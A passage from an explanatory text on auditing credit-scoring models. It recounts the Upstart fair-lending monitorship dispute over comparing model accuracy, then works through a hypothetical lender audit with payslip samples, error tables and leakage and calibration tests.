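The monitor considered Model 2 good enough. Upstart's average error varied with the test data, and about two times in three it would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty, so an extra 4.8 points couldn't matter much. Model 2 also predicted default alone just as well. In a separate experiment with simplified models, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans.

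Upstart replied that the right test was to compare the two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on five test samples are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is uncertain by about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative even though it did worse on all five samples.

Upstart was right that such a difference is real, but it might still be too small to matter, as the monitor argued. Neither method measures how large a loss of accuracy would matter to a business. With 20 samples that varied as much, the uncertainty would shrink to about 3.5 points and the monitor's rule would reject the same alternative. Under Upstart's rule, enough data could make even a trivial difference count. It would be better to set the acceptable loss in advance, as the monitor says some lenders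 already do, for example at the drop in accuracy that would make the lender rebuild its model.

The two sides never agreed. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) says that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It warns that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". In a joint announcement about the end of the monitorship, Upstart maintained that the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy too much and offered its own method, which the monitor did not validate.

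Even with this much access, the audit left the original complaint unresolved. Before the tests began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and had adjusted how it treated colleges with mostly minority students. The monitor tested only the changed model, so it couldn't determine how the earlier one had affected those colleges' graduates. Upstart updated its model again before the monitor finished assessing Model 2, so the monitor recommended a procedure instead of a particular model.

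### An audit of the two-stage lender

The invented lender has a fixed formula and a fixed definition of income stability, so it is easier to audit than Upstart. An auditor would need the lender's records, the network's estimates and some help from applicants.

The auditor can begin with the sum. A short program can recompute every decision in the lender's files, so the auditor doesn't need to take a sample. Any mismatch means the lender's code doesn't follow its published formula.

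Payslips take more work to collect. The auditor should ask for them before applicants know the result, so that the sample doesn't consist mainly of people with a refusal to dispute. The sample also needs enough people from any group that the network might misjudge. Suppose that 300 applicants with regular pay dates and 300 with irregular ones supply their payslips, with these results:

| | Regular pay dates | Irregular pay dates |
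| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in a | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of refusal for someone who should have a = 0.60 and b = 0.40 | 17% | 74% |

With 300 people in each group, chance would rarely move an average by more than 0.006, so the network clearly underestimates people with irregular pay dates. If they are a tenth of all applicants, the average error for everyone is only −0.008, which an auditor who didn't separate the groups could easily dismiss.

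To find out how much these errors matter, the auditor can intervene on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, replacing both a and b with verified values and applying the formula again:

| | Formula approves on verified values | Formula refuses on verified values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lender approved | 624 | 16 |
| Lender refused | 24 | 336 |

The approval rate barely changes, from 64.0% to 64.8%, but 40 of the 1,000 applicants (4.0%, give or take 1.2 percentage points) get a different decision. If 100 of the applicants have irregular pay dates and 8 of the 24 mistaken refusals are theirs, the lender wrongly refuses 8% of them and 1.8% of everyone else. The auditor should also replace a and b one at a time, in case errors in one hide errors in the other.

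These checks show how often the lender departs from its own formula, but not whether the formula is a good one.

Income stability is a fraction of 20 pay packets, so its true value is always a multiple of 0.05. To test for leakage, the auditor can round every estimate to the nearest multiple of 0.05 and check whether the formula still predicts repayment as well. As with concept bottleneck models, part of any drop in accuracy may come from losing legitimate information about uncertainty rather than leaked information.

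Rounding wouldn't remove a leak larger than 0.05, so a test using the payslips is better. The auditor takes borrowers with the same verified income stability and similar card use, and compares those whose stability the network overestimated with those whose stability it underestimated. Suppose there are 400 borrowers in each group, and 8% of the first group default but 16% of the second. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the estimate must contain information about repayment that income stability doesn't.

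The other input, b, comes from a card company. The auditor can compare it with applicants' own statements and, where the two differ, ask the card company for the original record. The man who disputed SCHUFA's date for his address didn't have that option.

The network's inputs and labels also need auditing. A nurse whose pay goes into two bank accounts will look less stable if the lender sees only one. Old loan files will show whether the lender counted someone who paid six months late as having repaid, which affects what the formula's probability means.

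The last step is to wait for repayments and check whether about 62% of borrowers with log-odds of 0.5 repay. The auditor can do this separately for people with regular and irregular pay dates. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so this check leaves them out. Upstart's monitor faced the same problem, since the training data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model had refused good borrowers, the monitor could not have found this from that data.

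The lender could learn about the applicants it refuses by approving a few of them at random. Suppose it lends to 200 applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is between 0.55 and 0.60, and 150 of them repay. That is 75%, give or take 6 points, so the lender has been too pessimistic about people just below its cutoff. If only 100 repay, the lender loses money but has better evidence that it was right to refuse such applicants.

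Every result that involves the network applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the lender retrains it, the errors in the estimate *a* may change even if the published formula stays the same, and the auditor will need a new set of payslips.
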